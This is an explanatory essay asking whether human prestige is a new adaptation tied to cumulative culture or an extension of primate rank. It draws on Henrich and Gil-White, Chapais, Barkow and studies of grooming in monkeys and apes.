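# Human prestige: a new adaptation or an extension of primate status?

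## Dominance, prestige and what counts as new in evolution

Prestige is rank that people freely grant to someone because they value that person's skill, knowledge or other benefits. Psychologists and anthropologists contrast it with dominance, which is rank that an individual gains and holds through force, threats or the power to make others worse off, and which others accept out of fear. Many social animals have dominance hierarchies. Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described one in chickens, the "pecking order", about a century ago, and *The centennial of the pecking order* (Strauss, Curley and colleagues, 2022) treats his work as the foundation of the field. Humans have dominance too, but they also seek out experts, listen to them and do them favours that nobody has demanded. Researchers disagree about whether this habit evolved in the human lineage to meet a need that no other primate has,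 or extends feelings that monkeys and apes already have towards some of their high-ranking companions.

### Yielding from fear and serving from choice

A low-ranking macaque eating fruit may leave without a fight when a stronger animal walks up. Dominant primates often get food this way because subordinates defer to them or avoid them (Vermande and Sterck, 2020, *How to Get the Biggest Slice of the Cake*). Earlier clashes have already made it predictable which of the two would win.

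In the Andaman Islands, by contrast, young men attached themselves to a good hunter, according to the anthropologist A. R. Radcliffe-Brown, whom *The Big Man Mechanism* (Henrich, Chudek and Boyd, 2015) quotes. They gave him what presents they could, helped him with work such as cutting a canoe, and joined his hunts and turtle expeditions. His opinion outweighed that of older men. Skill alone did not earn him this standing, since the islanders also looked for generosity, kindness and an even temper.

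Both the macaque and the young men show deference, which means yielding to, favouring or serving another individual, whether under threat or willingly. Both kinds of deference help to give someone rank, which Cheng et al. (2013) define as the degree of influence a person has over resources, conflicts and group decisions. If the deference stops, the stronger macaque can bite, whereas the hunter can only withhold his company and whatever comes with it. Lee and Yamamoto (2023), in *The Evolution of Prestige*, describe how subordinates fear a dominant individual and keep their distance, while admirers of a prestigious one try to get close.

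A person can have prestige without wealth or the power to punish. Henrich and colleagues report that foragers in the Kalahari Desert try to stop anyone from rising above the rest. The band insults the meat that a hunter brings home, the kill belongs to whoever owned the arrowhead, and a man who has had more than a couple of successes in a row takes time off to avoid envy. Skilled hunters still lead hunting parties informally, and their views have slightly more influence.

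One person can hold several kinds of rank at once. The Melanesian "Big Man", for example, leads without holding any office, and his inner circle rarely exceeds 80 people. Henrich and colleagues picture his following as a set of rings, with people in each ring deferring to him for different reasons. Kin and people who want to learn from him are at the centre. Around them are people who care little for his knowledge but can see that he gets things done. People at the edge comply because his followers could hurt them.

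The young men at the centre may want meat or protection, but they may also want to learn what the hunter knows. Social learning is learning by watching or interacting with others, and many animals do it. Cumulative culture, which is rarer, consists of skills and knowledge that build up over generations through social learning until no individual could invent them alone. For example, people took many lifetimes to work out which tree to use for a seagoing canoe, how to shape the hull and how to keep it upright. A young man starting from nothing probably couldn't build a safe one. Where survival depends on such knowledge, a good teacher is very valuable.

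Researchers use "dominance" and "prestige" in different ways, and Vermande and Sterck found no common vocabulary across the fields they compared. Some developmental psychologists call a child dominant if the child ends up with the toys, whether by grabbing or by cooperating, whereas biologists keep the word for one-sided outcomes in aggressive encounters. The definition of prestige matters more, because a careless choice can settle the question of its origins in advance. Lee and Yamamoto hold that prestige by definition evolved from the capacity for social learning, so they distinguish it from leverage, which is power that comes from holding something others want and cannot take by force. A female with a fertilisable egg has leverage over males, but they learn nothing from her. Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues (2025), in *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance*,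 define prestige more broadly, as freely conferred deference that typically tracks a person's ability to confer benefits. Under Lee and Yamamoto's definition, a monkey that courts a strong ally cannot be showing an early form of prestige, whatever it feels towards her, unless it is also learning from her. The broader definition leaves that possibility open, which is a good reason to prefer it when the origin of prestige is in dispute.

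### Adaptation, homology, convergence and co-option

An adaptation is a trait that natural selection spread or maintained because of some effect it has. The snowshoe hare's white winter coat is an adaptation for hiding from predators in snow, whereas the redness of blood is a by-product of haemoglobin, which selection favoured because it carries oxygen. The distinction matters for prestige because a habit of deferring to experts could be universal and useful without selection ever having favoured it for that use. People might instead be applying a general ability to notice who is worth knowing.

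Homology is similarity that two species inherited from a common ancestor. A human arm and a bat's wing both have one bone in the upper arm, two in the forearm, and then the bones of the wrist and fingers, because both descend from the forelimb of an early mammal. Convergence is similarity that evolved separately under similar pressures. Birds and bats both fly, but their last common ancestor did not, and birds' wings are formed from feathers while bats' wings are skin stretched between long fingers.

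Co-option is the use of an existing trait for a new function, with or without later modification. Dinosaurs that could not fly had feathers, probably for warmth or display. Some of their descendants began to use feathers in flight, and selection then reshaped those feathers into the stiff, lopsided vanes of a modern wing. A flight feather is thus both an inherited structure and a new adaptation. The same could be true of prestige. Calling it an "extension" of primate status might mean that humans use an old tendency unchanged in new settings, or that selection reshaped the old tendency for a new function.

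Behaviour leaves few fossils, so biologists infer its history mostly from living species. The human line split from that of chimpanzees and bonobos about six to eight million years ago, and from that of macaques perhaps 25 to 30 million years ago. If all these species share a tendency, the simplest explanation is that it arose once in a common ancestor, since this requires fewer evolutionary changes than several separate origins. A tendency found only in humans is more likely to be recent, but this inference is sound only if researchers have looked for the tendency in other species, and few have looked for prestige. According to Lee and Yamamoto, most researchers have assumed that prestige is exclusive to humans, reasoning that only humans imitate one another with high fidelity, and have studied other animals' hierarchies almost entirely in terms of dominance.

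### Four levels at which prestige could be new

Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs but convergent as wings, so whether they count as "the same thing" depends on whether we compare the bones or the flying surface. Similarly, whether human prestige is new depends on which level we compare, and there are at least four: the function that selection favoured, the cues that trigger deference, the emotions and motives behind it, and the brain circuits that produce them.

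The best-known theory of prestige is mainly a claim about its function. In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that the psychology of prestige evolved to improve the information people get from one another. If they are right, the function is new, since no other primate depends on cumulative culture as humans do. But if selection favoured deference because it won over useful partners of any sort, the function could be far older than humanity, since other primates also need to win over partners. Vermande and Sterck note that force is a poor way to get grooming or help in a fight, because the partner can withhold them.

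Cues are the signs by which an individual chooses whom to defer to. A macaque can use size, posture and the memory of past fights. A human learner looks for skill and success and, as Henrich and colleagues argue, for the attention, deference and imitation that other learners give. Many of the things people admire, such as skill at surgery or chess, are recent, and people did not inherit detectors for them. A brain that can learn will attach an old response to a new sign within one lifetime, without genetic change, so a long list of peculiarly human grounds for admiration is weak evidence that the admiration itself is new. A built-in readiness to copy whomever others are copying, whatever the skill, would be a better candidate for a specifically human cue.

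The emotional and motivational contrast between fear and admiration is good evidence that prestige differs from dominance, but it does not establish that prestige is new in evolution. Wanting to be near a valued companion is an old motive in mammals. Infants want to be near their mothers, and many adult primates have preferred partners. The young Andaman man's wish to stay close to the hunter could therefore be quite unlike a subordinate's fear and still be inherited from earlier primates. Showing that the motive is new would require comparing it with the friendliest feelings other primates have towards high-ranking animals, as well as the most fearful.

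An old brain circuit can take on a new function and respond to new cues. Writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for natural selection to have produced a brain region for it, yet practised readers rely on a particular patch of visual cortex that evolved for seeing other things. Similarly, a brain region that responds to high-ranking individuals in both monkeys and people would be evidence of shared machinery, but it would not show what that machinery does for each species.

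A young man's attraction to an expert could have the same ancestry as a monkey's attraction to a strong ally and run on much the same circuits, yet respond to cues that the monkey would never notice and persist because it gets him taught. The tendency would then be a new adaptation in its function and an extension of primate status in its motive and circuits, and these descriptions would conflict only if they referred to the same level of explanation.

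### Barkow's single drive for rank

Before 2001, a prominent evolutionary account treated human status as continuous with animal dominance. The anthropologist Jerome Barkow developed this view from the 1970s onwards, most fully in his 1989 book *Darwin, Sex and Status*, whose recurring themes include sexual selection and the human preoccupation with self-esteem and relative standing. He began with ancestors who had a single hierarchy based on fighting ability. He argued that females who also favoured good providers would have left more offspring, as would males who lost fights but competed instead for resources and in making and using tools. Males also gained by choosing skilled females. In this way, competition for rank gradually broadened from one scale into many, each with its own standard of excellence, until a farmer could compare himself only with other farmers and not with the blacksmith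 or the aristocrat.

Barkow argued that the cues to status multiplied while the underlying drive stayed the same, so he expected the older form, dominance, to resurface. A person who loses a contest of wit or taste, for example, may want to hit the winner. When a society falls apart, people come to respect the men who control weapons and food, and children learn from them. He also doubted that deference is ever "freely" given in any clear sense, citing hostages who come to admire their captors.

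These cases show that fear and respect mix in real relationships, but not that one evolved from the other. Measurements of how people seek rank do not settle the question either. *Dominance and Prestige*, a review of the two strategies, cites some work that found no correlation between people's use of dominance and their use of prestige, and other work that found a positive one. Even a well-established positive correlation would be consistent with two separately evolved systems, since an ambitious person has reason to use both.

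Henrich and Gil-White agreed with Barkow that people learn more useful things by attending to the successful, but they drew a sharper line between dominance and prestige. They argued that dominance, which rests on force or the threat of force, is far older than prestige, which is freely given deference, and that the two have separate evolutionary histories. A third possibility is that human prestige is homologous with something in primate hierarchies other than dominance, since primate rank may never have rested on fear alone. In the 1960s the primatologist Michael Chance, whose ideas Barkow drew on, argued that low-ranking animals watch high-ranking ones fearfully in some species, such as macaques, and in a more relaxed and friendly way in others, such as chimpanzees.

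The present debate has three main positions. In their information goods theory, Henrich and Gil-White argue that prestige is a new adaptation that arose alongside cumulative culture, because learners who deferred to skilled people gained better access to what those people knew. On a second view, prestige grew out of "proto-prestige", an attraction that other primates feel towards high-ranking individuals who are useful partners, and humans co-opted this attraction once culture gave them many more things to be good at. On a third view, people defer in return for benefits of any kind, including organising a group as well as teaching and sharing expertise. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) and Price and Van Vugt's (2011) work on why people follow leaders lend support to this view.

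## The case that prestige arose with cumulative culture

Information goods theory treats a skilled person's knowledge as a good, like meat or tools, that learners can get in exchange for deference. In *The evolution of prestige*, Henrich and Gil-White argued that natural selection produced the psychology of prestige in stages, each of which made the next advantageous.

### From choosing a model to paying for access

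Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2015), in *Cultural Evolution*, review mathematical models in which selection favours copying others when problems are hard to solve alone and the environment changes at a moderate pace. Genes can supply the right behaviour in a very stable environment, and parents' solutions are useless in one that changes completely every generation. Climates became much less steady over the past five million years, which probably pushed many species towards social learning. Humans went furthest and now depend on techniques that a newcomer has little hope of reinventing. The nineteenth-century explorers Burke and Wills prepared extensively for their journey into the Australian interior, but died there because they did not know how Aboriginal people removed the poisons from local plants.

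A learner who ranks the possible models, meaning the people available to learn from, and copies the best will do better than one who copies at random. The simplest cue is visible skill, such as a spear that flies further than other people's. When skill is hard to see, a learner can go by success and copy whoever has more wealth, friends or wives. Henrich and colleagues argue that selection for careful ranking began as our ancestors became able to reproduce the details of what they saw. An animal that learns only the location of food from its companions loses little by watching a clumsy one, but a person learning a whole method of making arrows needs to watch a good arrow-maker.

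Much of what a good arrow-maker knows is hard to learn from a distance. Henrich and Gil-White therefore proposed that learners evolved a disposition to ingratiate themselves with their chosen models, which let them get closer and stay longer, and so copy more accurately and completely. Once everyone could rank models, everyone wanted the same few, and learners had to compete for them. According to Henrich and colleagues, they compete by offering gifts, public praise, help with the model's projects and a respectful hearing in conversation. This treatment gives experts a reason to tolerate learners' company and even to teach them. Cheng (2020) notes in *Dominance, prestige, and the role of leveling in human social hierarchy* that experts who get nothing in return are unlikely to go on supplying benefits, or may take them to more willing followers.

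Deference is usually public, so a newcomer can learn from it. Suppose a boy joins a camp and sees that the other young men watch one hunter, fall silent when he speaks and hold their bows as he does. The boy can infer whom they consider the best without having seen a hunt. The tendency to copy people whom others already respect, attend to or copy is called prestige bias. It should help most when the learner is inexperienced or the skill is hard to judge. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) tested for it in children, using demonstrators who differed only in how much bystanders looked at them. ASU News' *From leadership to influencers* (2026) describes simulations in which natural selection favoured following prestige.

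The shortcut can mislead when people follow someone only because others do, since they add to that person's apparent merit without having judged it. A prestigious hunter could also exploit his admirers, perhaps by telling them that they will succeed if they give him half their meat. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich describe a proposal that people evolved, as a defence, to doubt claims that the speaker's own actions do not back up. For example, a hunter who recommends a risky plant persuades more people if he eats it himself.

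In this sequence, learners rank models before they begin to defer to them. A species could therefore copy its most skilled members selectively without deferring to them, if it could learn all it needed by watching. Selective copying in apes would be evidence that they can rank models, but a researcher would also have to see the learners do something for the skilled animal before calling it prestige in Henrich and Gil-White's sense.

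Stone tools give a rough date for the process. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich argue that human ancestors have relied for at least 1.8 million years on tools that are hard to invent or master alone. Even with a finished tool to copy and no time limit, healthy modern adults cannot match the work of expert makers of Acheulean tools, which are best known for their hand-axes. In the few societies that still use stone tools, apprentices need many years to become expert. At 25 years to a generation, 1.8 million years is about 70,000 generations, which is ample time for a new adaptation to evolve. But the tools are evidence only that people had difficult things to learn. The idea that apprentices of that time honoured their teachers is a guess based on what people do now.

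### How learners and experts should behave

If learners defer to skilled people in exchange for access to them, skilled people should have prestige. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019), in *Prestige-biased social learning*, recount the evidence that Henrich and Gil-White offered. Ethnographers of foraging societies describe respect for good hunters, able fighters and people with supernatural knowledge, and a study of adolescents found that boys gave prestige to good athletes. Some cases that fit a theory can always be found by looking for them, so a later, more systematic search is better evidence. Garfield and colleagues (2018) examined more than 1,000 ethnographic texts about leadership in 60 cultures and also found that prestige was associated with knowledge and skill. However, because these texts were about leaders, they are less informative about experts whom people admire but do not follow.

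Learners should also stay close to the people they admire and do things for them. The young Andaman men who attached themselves to a good hunter fit this prediction closely. Henrich and colleagues also cite the anthropologist Robert Paine, who wrote of northern Canadian foragers that "acknowledged expertise attracts, though perhaps only temporarily", a following of dependent people. The hunter welcomes them because having followers is one of the main rewards of his expertise. The following may be temporary because people who come to learn have less reason to stay once they have learned what the expert can teach. Followers who wanted meat or protection would stay for as long as the hunter could provide them. Paine does not explain in that sentence why followers left, though, and they might have found a luckier hunter.

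The theory predicts that admirers will watch a prestigious person closely, because they learn by watching, whereas people who are afraid of someone tend to look away. Cheng lists averted gaze among the signs of submission to dominant individuals, along with fear and shame. But when Cheng et al. tracked observers' eye movements, dominant and prestigious people both drew extra attention, so the amount of looking does not separate the two kinds of rank. People have good reason to watch someone who might hurt them. A better test of the theory would examine whether observers study what the person's hands are doing and whether they look away when the person looks back.

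Older people have had longer to learn, so Henrich and Gil-White predicted that they would tend to have more prestige, and cited ethnographic surveys of the treatment of the old. Later fieldwork, reviewed by Jiménez and Mesoudi, suggests that prestige rises with age and then declines. Respect follows this pattern among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, so do hunting reputation and hunting success, since skill peaks at about 40 to 55. This pattern fits the theory better than the original prediction did, because a learner should prefer the most skilled person to the oldest. In three Fijian villages, age helped to predict whom people would choose to learn from about medicinal plants. The researchers reasoned that it is hard to tell whether a plant remedy has worked, so learners use age as a sign of experience.

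Age should matter less when knowledge goes out of date. In one study of Tsimane villages, a disproportionate share of the men whom people named as important were born in the 1970s. The researchers suggested that missionaries had trained these men to speak both Spanish and Tsimane, which made them more useful in dealings with outsiders than elders who knew more about plants. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result, and "important" in this study often meant that a man held a formal post. The explanation also fits any theory in which people honour whoever is currently useful.

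A more distinctive prediction is that a prestigious person's influence will spread beyond the field in which they earned it. Henrich and colleagues imagine a girl who wants to become a great hunter and watches the best one in her community. He sets out early, eats a lot of carrots, says a short prayer before he shoots, puts charcoal on his face and adds a third feather to his arrows. Any of these might contribute to his success, and he may not know which do, so her safest course is to copy most of them. Learners who do this will pick up many useless habits along with the useful ones. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich use the same reasoning to explain why musicians and athletes can increase sales of milk and underpants. People may also agree with an expert on unrelated matters without being persuaded, in return for the chance to learn from them.

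Jiménez and Mesoudi see some contradiction here, because Henrich and Gil-White described prestige as specific to a domain in one place and as carrying influence beyond it in another. The two statements are compatible if people earn prestige for a particular skill and others then pay attention to them on many other matters. But that would make the prediction rather loose, since a hunter who was influential only about hunting would also fit the theory. A sharper prediction would specify when influence should spread. According to the bundling argument, it should spread furthest where learners find it hardest to tell what causes success, and learners should copy an expert's diet or daily routine more readily than, say, his opinions about a marriage dispute.

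The theory also implies that an expert who bullies learners will lose their gifts and help, because learners choose whom to follow and can leave. Cheng reports that prestigious people tend to be kind, humble and generous, while dominant people are more aggressive and put their own interests first. The Andaman Islanders whom Radcliffe-Brown described likewise wanted an even temper in the men they followed. Generosity is weaker support for the theory than kindness or patience, because people might honour a generous person simply for the meat they receive. Jiménez and Mesoudi trace the prediction that generous people will have prestige to a later book by Henrich, not to the 2001 paper.

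Some respected experts do not share what they know. *Ethnoscientific expertise and knowledge specialisation in 55 traditional cultures* (2021) distinguishes people with visible manual skills, such as toolmakers, who often taught, from specialists in uncommon problems such as illness, who used secret knowledge to help clients. Toolmakers are the kind of expert Henrich and Gil-White had in mind. A healer's patients pay for a cure and benefit just as much if they learn nothing. A healer might still have an apprentice who pays for lessons, but most of the healer's respect comes from people who will never practise the craft.

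Henrich and colleagues accept that people can gain prestige by providing other benefits, such as access to a large circle of friends and allies. But they maintain that information must have a central role, because young children use signs of prestige in deciding whom to imitate, and people ask skilled athletes for advice on many subjects besides sport. The athletes are the weaker example, since people may assume that someone who is good at one thing is generally competent, or may just want an excuse to talk to a star. The children's behaviour is harder to explain without learning. A child who imitates a stranger because other people were looking at that stranger gets no meat, protection or friendship in return.

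Much of the ethnographic evidence fits more than one theory. A follower who wanted an ally or a share of the catch would also stay close, bring gifts and avoid bad-tempered leaders. A theory based on learning also predicts that followers will copy the people they defer to, use one another's deference to decide whom to copy, and lose interest in an expert who has nothing left to teach them.

### When deference is worth its price

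An example with invented figures shows how, under this theory, deference could benefit a novice. Suppose that an expert hunter brings home 5 kg more meat a day than a novice. A novice who watches from afar eventually closes 30% of the gap, gaining 1.5 kg a day. One who learns in the expert's company closes 70%, gaining 3.5 kg, or 2 kg more than by watching from afar. If the novice gives the expert gifts and help worth 0.5 kg a day in return for this company, deferring yields a net gain of 1.5 kg a day.

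Now suppose the novice belongs to a species that copies poorly. Watching from afar closes 5% of the gap and close company closes 8%. The extra 3% is worth only 0.15 kg a day, so a novice who gives up 0.5 kg a day for it ends up 0.35 kg worse off, and selection would work against the habit.

A learner's net gain from deferring to an expert is G × (a − f) − c, where G is the gap between expert and novice, a is the share of the gap that the learner can close with access to the expert, f is the share the learner can close without deferring, and c is what the learner loses by deferring. If G is 5 kg and c is 0.5 kg, access must close more than an additional 10% of the gap for deference to be worthwhile.

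| Illustrative case, with a gap of 5 kg a day | Watching from afar | With access | Cost of deference | Net effect of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good copier | 30% (1.5 kg) | 70% (3.5 kg) | 0.5 kg | +1.5 kg |
| Poor copier | 5% (0.25 kg) | 8% (0.4 kg) | 0.5 kg | −0.35 kg |
| Good copier, skill easy to see from afar | 65% (3.25 kg) | 70% (3.5 kg) | 0.5 kg | −0.25 kg |
| Poor copier, very cheap deference | 5% (0.25 kg) | 8% (0.4 kg) | 0.05 kg | +0.1 kg |

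Good copying alone is not enough to produce prestige. In the third case, the learner copies very well but has no reason to defer to the expert, because the skill is on open display. Henrich and Gil-White's theory also requires skills that a learner can master only up close or with the expert's cooperation, and experts who can send people away.

The size of the gap also matters, and cumulative culture tends to widen it. Where each individual can invent everything the species knows, experts seldom stay far ahead for long. Once knowledge has built up over many generations, someone who has mastered it can do things a beginner would never discover. If the gap in the example were 20 kg instead of 5 kg, even the poor copier's extra 3% would be worth 0.6 kg, slightly more than the 0.5 kg given up to get it.

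Competition determines how much of the gain the expert keeps. The good copier would benefit from giving up anything worth less than 2 kg, so if ten novices want a place beside one hunter, they may offer well over 0.5 kg. The hunter should accept any offer that outweighs the trouble of having a novice along, such as lost game that the novice scares away. Both sides can gain from the exchange, which would explain why nobody has to enforce it.

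The last row of the table counts against the claim that only humans should have prestige. If deference takes almost no time or effort, as with a few minutes of grooming, even a poor copier benefits from it. The theory therefore does not strictly rule out prestige in species that copy badly, but it predicts that their deference to skilled companions will take little effort and be easy for observers to miss.

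### Chimpanzee culture and the human threshold

According to Jiménez and Mesoudi, Henrich and Gil-White thought that probably only humans copy accurately enough for prestige to have evolved. In 2001 there was little reason to think that any ape had cumulative culture. Two studies from 2024 have weakened that assumption.

Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues gave a puzzle box to two groups of chimpanzees, 66 in all, at a sanctuary in Zambia (*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, 2024). To get food, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold a drawer open, put the ball in and close the drawer. None of them solved it in three months, though they had everything they needed. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned the skill. The way it spread through the animals' social networks indicated that they were learning from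 one another.

These chimpanzees learned from others a skill they had failed to invent, which is an essential part of cumulative culture. But humans supplied the invention, and no chimpanzee improved on it. Three months is also short compared with the many generations over which wild populations could find a solution by chance. The experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees can pass on a skill they could not invent themselves, but weaker evidence that they build one such skill on another.

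In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* (2024), Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues looked for cumulative culture in wild chimpanzees. Some chimpanzees use several tools in sequence, for example a stout stick to make a hole into a termite nest and then a thin stem with a frayed end to fish out the insects. The researchers compared the foraging techniques that different populations share with genetic traces of past migration between them. Populations that shared these complex techniques tended to have exchanged migrants, while simpler behaviour followed migration less closely. This would be expected if complex techniques are hard to reinvent and spread when chimpanzees that know them migrate. Similar habitats may explain part of the correlation, but the weaker link between simpler behaviour and migration makes them less likely to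 explain all of it. Gunasekaram and colleagues concluded that chimpanzees have a few instances of cumulative culture and that it never developed far.

A defender of information goods theory can reply that the difference in degree is what matters. Chimpanzees may have a small gap between expert and novice, and may gain little from extra access to experts. Young chimpanzees also learn much of their tool use beside their mothers, who benefit genetically when their offspring feed well and so need no deference in return. Henrich and Gil-White thought prestige solved the problem of finding the best model in the whole group, beyond one's own family. Human foragers have far more to learn, and the person who knows most about tracking or poisons is often not a parent. Chudek, Muthukrishna and Henrich likewise argue that our ancestors were unusual in how heavily and faithfully they relied on social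 learning, which other species also do to some extent.

This reply is reasonable, but it replaces the theory's sharp boundary with a gradient. Deference to skilled individuals should now increase with how much learners can gain from non-relatives, and prestige need no longer be absent wherever cumulative culture is absent. Chimpanzee populations with complex tool use would then be the best place to look for a faint version of prestige, such as young adults who groom or support an unrelated expert more than her rank would explain. Neither of the 2024 teams studied deference, so their results don't settle whether this happens. But Gunasekaram and colleagues trace the beginnings of cumulative culture to the common ancestor of chimpanzees and humans. If they are right, prestige could have evolved for the purpose Henrich and Gil-White proposed and still have begun before the human line separated.

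## The case that prestige grew out of primate rank

Henrich and Gil-White attributed the origin of prestige to the needs of learners. The primatologist Bernard Chapais argued in 2015 that it descends instead from proto-prestige, the attraction that monkeys and apes feel towards useful high-ranking companions. He saw no need for a second route to high rank with its own evolutionary history.

### Five claims about competence

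Chapais's first claim is that dominance is itself a kind of competence. To rise in rank, a monkey has to judge opponents, win fights and keep allies, and some monkeys do these things better than others. He concluded that competence is the only way to reach high status. In his view, nobody has status from dominance alone, because being good at dominance also wins some prestige.

This is his weakest claim. A skilled mugger's gang may admire him, but his standing among his victims rests on fear, not on admiration for his skill. The claim could also become true by definition if "competence" comes to mean anything that gets an individual to the top.

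The second claim is that primate rank has a competitive side and a cooperative side. A high-ranking animal can take food and threaten others, but she can also protect a companion, join her in a quarrel or let her feed at a good tree. A female macaque might drive a subordinate away from fruit and later defend her against a third monkey. Others therefore have reasons to seek her company as well as to avoid her.

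Third, Chapais argued that competence gives humans and other primates the same general kind of power, which comes from others' dependence on them. A monkey who often needs help in fights depends heavily on a strong ally if no one else in the group is strong enough to help. If five others could help just as well, the ally has little power over her. The only healer in a village has similar power over the sick, and loses some of it when a second healer moves in.

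Chapais's fourth claim is that humans' admiration for experts is homologous with other primates' attraction to high-ranking individuals. The fifth is that once cumulative culture had given humans many more things to be good at, they co-opted this attraction and so came to differ in status in a vast number of activities.

The fourth claim does not follow from the second and third. Monkeys and people could both depend on useful companions but have separately evolved ways of winning them over, as birds and bats separately evolved wings. Chapais needs evidence that monkeys and apes are widely drawn to high-ranking companions for reasons other than fear.

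### Respect, contempt and looking up

The anthropologists Matthew Gervais and Daniel Fessler have described what the inherited feeling might be like. They treat respect as a sentiment, a lasting attitude towards a particular individual that makes some emotions more likely and others less. Someone who respects a hunter tends to feel concern if he falls ill and guilt after cheating him. Respect depends on how effective the other person seems in matters the observer cares about. A little respect produces tolerance, and more produces deference, imitation and a willingness to follow.

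In their account, contempt is the absence of respect. People who feel contempt for someone look down on him, care little about his misfortunes and get angry with him easily. Unlike hatred, contempt does not include a wish to hurt him for its own sake.

Gervais and Fessler suggest that an early form of respect, "protorespect", may have drawn animals towards high-ranking companions who could give them unique benefits. The idea of "looking up" to someone may be even older and come from fights in which size mattered. They also point out that dominant animals in many species are indifferent to low-ranking companions they could easily replace, or exploit them, but tolerate more valuable ones.

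Chapais (2017) replied to their article in *Dominance as a competence domain*, explaining why protorespect and human respect should be related. If dominance is a domain of competence, then a monkey drawn to a high-ranking companion and a person drawn to a good surgeon are both responding to competence. Chapais also argued that if dominant primates have an early form of contempt for subordinates, looking down on followers may be intrinsic to human leadership, though how far leaders express it depends on their social and ecological circumstances. For example, a Kalahari hunter whose band insults the meat he brings home has little opportunity to show contempt, even if he feels it.

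Observing how dominant animals treat subordinates could reveal whether a species has anything like respect. A subordinate who is friendly to a dominant animal may simply be afraid of her. A dominant animal has much less to fear from a subordinate, so if she treats useful subordinates better than useless ones, she probably values them.

### Grooming up the hierarchy

Monkeys and apes groom one another by picking through each other's fur, which removes dirt and parasites and helps them form bonds. Grooming takes time that an animal could spend feeding or resting, so researchers use it to judge which companions an animal is willing to invest in.

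In 1977 the primatologist Robert Seyfarth proposed a model of grooming among female monkeys. He assumed that females groom others in return for benefits that high-ranking females are best able to provide, such as help in fights and tolerance around food. All females should therefore want to groom the top-ranking one, but her time is limited, so they have to compete for it.

Suppose five females rank in the order A, B, C, D, E. B can push aside the three below her, so she gets most of the time with A. C rarely gets near A but can keep D and E away from B, so she mostly grooms B. In the same way, D ends up grooming C, and E ends up grooming D. All four would prefer to groom A, but most grooming is between neighbours in rank, and more of it goes up the hierarchy than down.

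The pattern is common. In *Grooming, competition and social rank among female primates*, Schino (2001) combined published data on 27 social groups from 14 species. He found that attraction to high-ranking animals, attraction to kin and competition for partners all significantly influenced who groomed whom, which confirmed most of Seyfarth's predictions. He also noted that there was too little information about the monkeys of Central and South America.

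In *Grooming Up the Hierarchy*, Tiddi, Aureli and Schino (2012) studied wild tufted capuchins in Iguazú National Park, Argentina. They observed nine females in one group between June 2006 and March 2007, for a total of 72 combinations of groomer and recipient. After controlling for kinship, they found that females gave more grooming to higher-ranking partners and to partners close to their own rank. High-ranking females also matched their grooming to their partners' rank more closely than low-ranking females did. Seyfarth's model predicts this difference because low-ranking females lose the competition for high-ranking partners.

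Other groups fit less well. Tiddi and colleagues mention two earlier studies of capuchins, one in captivity, in which females groomed down the hierarchy. In *The dynamics of grooming interactions*, a 2019 study of female mandrills, only about 26% of grooming effort went up the hierarchy in the first of two periods. Two low-ranking females spent a lot of time grooming the lowest-ranking one, who had a dependent infant. Without her, the figure was about 45%, not significantly different from what the researchers would expect if rank made no difference.

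Seyfarth's model may also predict the right grooming pattern for the wrong reason. De Waal and Luttrell (1986), in *The similarity principle underlying social bonding among female rhesus monkeys*, observed 20 females in a captive group for three years and confirmed only some elements of the model. They proposed that females bond with others who resemble them, and examined age and social class as well as rank. If so, females close in rank will groom one another a lot even without competition to groom the top female.

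New World monkeys separated from the ancestors of Old World monkeys and apes roughly 40 million years ago. If females in both branches tend to groom higher-ranking partners, the simplest explanation is that they inherited the tendency from a common ancestor, which was also an ancestor of humans. This is the best argument for homology from the grooming data, but evidence from rats weakens it. *Experimental evidence for reciprocity in allogrooming among wild-type Norway rats* (2017) found that rats also groom dominant partners more than subordinate ones. Either the tendency is much older than primates, or it evolves easily wherever some animals have power over others, in which case monkeys and humans could have acquired it separately.

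### What groomers get back

Help in fights is valuable to macaques because their rank depends on it. Chapais and his colleagues tested this by assembling small groups of captive Japanese macaques. Daughters in this species normally take a rank close to their mother's, but a female from a high-ranking family could lose her position when she was housed without her relatives among females from a lower-ranking family. Females could also ally with non-relatives and rise above sisters who had outranked them. *Prosociality in a despotic society* (2023), a later study of the same species, cautions that this last result came from artificial groups and may not apply to natural ones.

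The experiments support Chapais's claim that a powerful friend is worth having. They are harder to reconcile with his claim that rank reflects competence, since a young female may rank high because of her mother and sisters. Her companions still gain from her friendship because it brings her relatives' support. They would then be attracted by her usefulness, and personal skill is only one source of that.

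It is less clear whether groomers actually get help in return. Schino (2007), in *Grooming and agonistic support*, combined 36 studies of 14 species and found a positive correlation of 0.154 between grooming and support in fights. This accounts for only about 2% of the variation, so other factors largely determine who helps whom. But fights in which a third animal intervenes are rare and therefore hard to measure well, so the real relationship could be stronger.

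In *Grooming and coalitions in Japanese macaques (Macaca fuscata)*, Schino and two colleagues analysed a large set of observations of captive females. The females gave most support to the companions who groomed them most, even after the researchers took kinship, rank and time spent together into account. Yet being groomed did not make a female more likely to support her groomer in the short term. This is hard to explain if females trade each grooming session for a particular favour. It makes more sense if repeated grooming gradually makes a female fond of a companion, and she helps the companions she is fond of.

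Tiddi and colleagues looked for three kinds of return for grooming among their capuchins. Dominant females were no more likely to support the subordinates who groomed them most, and were just as aggressive towards them. But they fed within three metres of these subordinates more often, which the researchers counted as tolerance. The researchers suggest that females did not need to groom one another for support because they could get it from the group's dominant male.

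The benefit a dominant can offer in return for grooming also depends on the food supply. Henzi, Barrett and colleagues (2003) evaluated Seyfarth's model in female baboons in *Effect of resource competition on the long-term allocation of grooming*. A dominant baboon can trade access to food only if she can keep others away from it. When food is scattered, a subordinate can eat without her permission, and the best return for grooming may be more grooming. Tiddi and colleagues report that a study of chacma baboons found no exchange of grooming for support. They also cite a comparison of 38 groups from 16 species, which found that behavior could vary within a species with the steepness of the hierarchy. Animals in shallow hierarchies returned grooming for grooming, while those in steep ones exchanged it for the benefits of rank.

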